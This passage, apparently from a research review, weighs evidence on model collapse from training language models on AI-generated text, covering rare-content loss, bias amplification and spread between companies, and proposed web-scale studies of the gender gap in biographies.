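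Their eight definitions fall into three families: rising loss on real data, a distorted distribution (such as missing rare cases or invented content), and a smaller benefit from extra data. In an early version of Shumailov and colleagues' work, the perplexity of OPT-125m rose and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. The researchers called this collapse, even though the loss didn't grow without limit, because later models wrote text that the original never would have.

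The evidence on general performance mostly favours Schaeffer and colleagues. In Wang's single-model runs, perplexity after seven rounds was 93.45 points higher than in the all-human control when all the text was synthetic, but only 0.93 points higher when a quarter of it was, which is close to the current share of synthetic text on the web.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about time is weaker for rare content. In a simple model that resamples *D* examples every round, the expected number of rounds until only one kind of example survives is proportional to *D* times the entropy of the original data. They calculate that with a web-sized *D*, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. But rare cases disappear much sooner. A case with three copies in the data has about a 5% chance of vanishing in a single round, whether *D* is 30,000 or 30 trillion. Schaeffer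 and colleagues do expect some rare content to be lost, often at the expense of minority groups, but they don't know how much.

The collapse research could still apply to deployed models if bias grows under milder conditions than those that ruin performance. Schaeffer and colleagues leave this possibility open, noting that the theory of accumulating data covers only average loss. In the biography experiment by Proskurina and colleagues, the gender gap widened in the first round while general ability barely changed. This shows that bias can grow early, but the model trained on wholly synthetic biographies, so the experiment doesn't show that bias grows under mild conditions.

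Starting each model afresh is another realistic condition that counts against the reply. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no frontier model that continued from its predecessor's weights, and Roe and colleagues found that planted traits mostly stopped growing when each model started afresh. But in the news experiment with a falling share of disadvantaged prompts, Llama-3.1-8B restarted every round and still ended 4 points further right with synthetic text than with human text.

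The theory from earlier sections gives a rough estimate for a mixing fraction of 0.24. Taori and Hashimoto's limit on bias is 1/(1 − 0.24), or about 1.3 times the error of a single training run, so the loop could add at most about a third to the distortion that one run causes. When models supply four-fifths of the data, the limit is five times the error of a single run.

At present levels of AI text, the spread of bias from one company's model to another's looks like a bigger concern than runaway growth. In the example where A's human data has a gap of 0 and B's has a gap of 0.60, a mixing fraction of 0.24 gives A's model a gap of 0.12 and B's a gap of 0.48. These results are calculated rather than observed, and they assume that each company takes all its synthetic text from the other.

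### From the laboratory to the web

Dated web samples are the easiest place to look for such a spread. Researchers could collect biographies from every year of Common Crawl, starting well before ChatGPT's release, and measure how the qualifications gap changes. They would need to check the AI-text detector separately on men's and women's biographies. If it wrongly flags women's biographies as AI-written more often than men's, sorting pages into human and AI text will itself create a gap.

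Successive releases of an open model family offer a second series. A laboratory could score each release on the same hidden biographies and compare the results with the share of web text that was AI-generated when the developer collected its training data. A rising gap would be only suggestive, because developers usually also change the data filters, model size and alignment training between releases.

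A laboratory could run a controlled experiment by following a published training recipe to train two models on the same recent crawl. It would leave the crawl unchanged for the first model. For the second, it would replace every page that a detector flags as AI text with a human-written page of similar length and topic. Comparing the models would show how detectable AI text affects a model's bias, although both training sets would still contain any AI text the detector missed.

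Researchers could use a natural experiment to test deployed models directly. Since January 2025, the AI share has risen by 10.8 percentage points a year on English-only pages and by 4.8 on pages without English, according to Visokay and colleagues. If AI text widens the gender gap, deployed models' gaps should grow faster in English than in, say, German. Suppose the English gap grows from 10 to 16 points over several releases and the German gap from 10 to 13. The extra 3 points are evidence of an effect only if the two gaps would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which researchers could check on models from before 2022. Even then, 3 points might underestimate the effect, because a model that learns a bias from English text may carry it over into German.

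A cleaner case would arise if a large site full of AI-written biographies suddenly blocked one developer's crawler but not another's. The two companies' next models would then differ in their exposure to that site for a reason unrelated to their own biases. To use the case, researchers would need to know when each company collected its training text.
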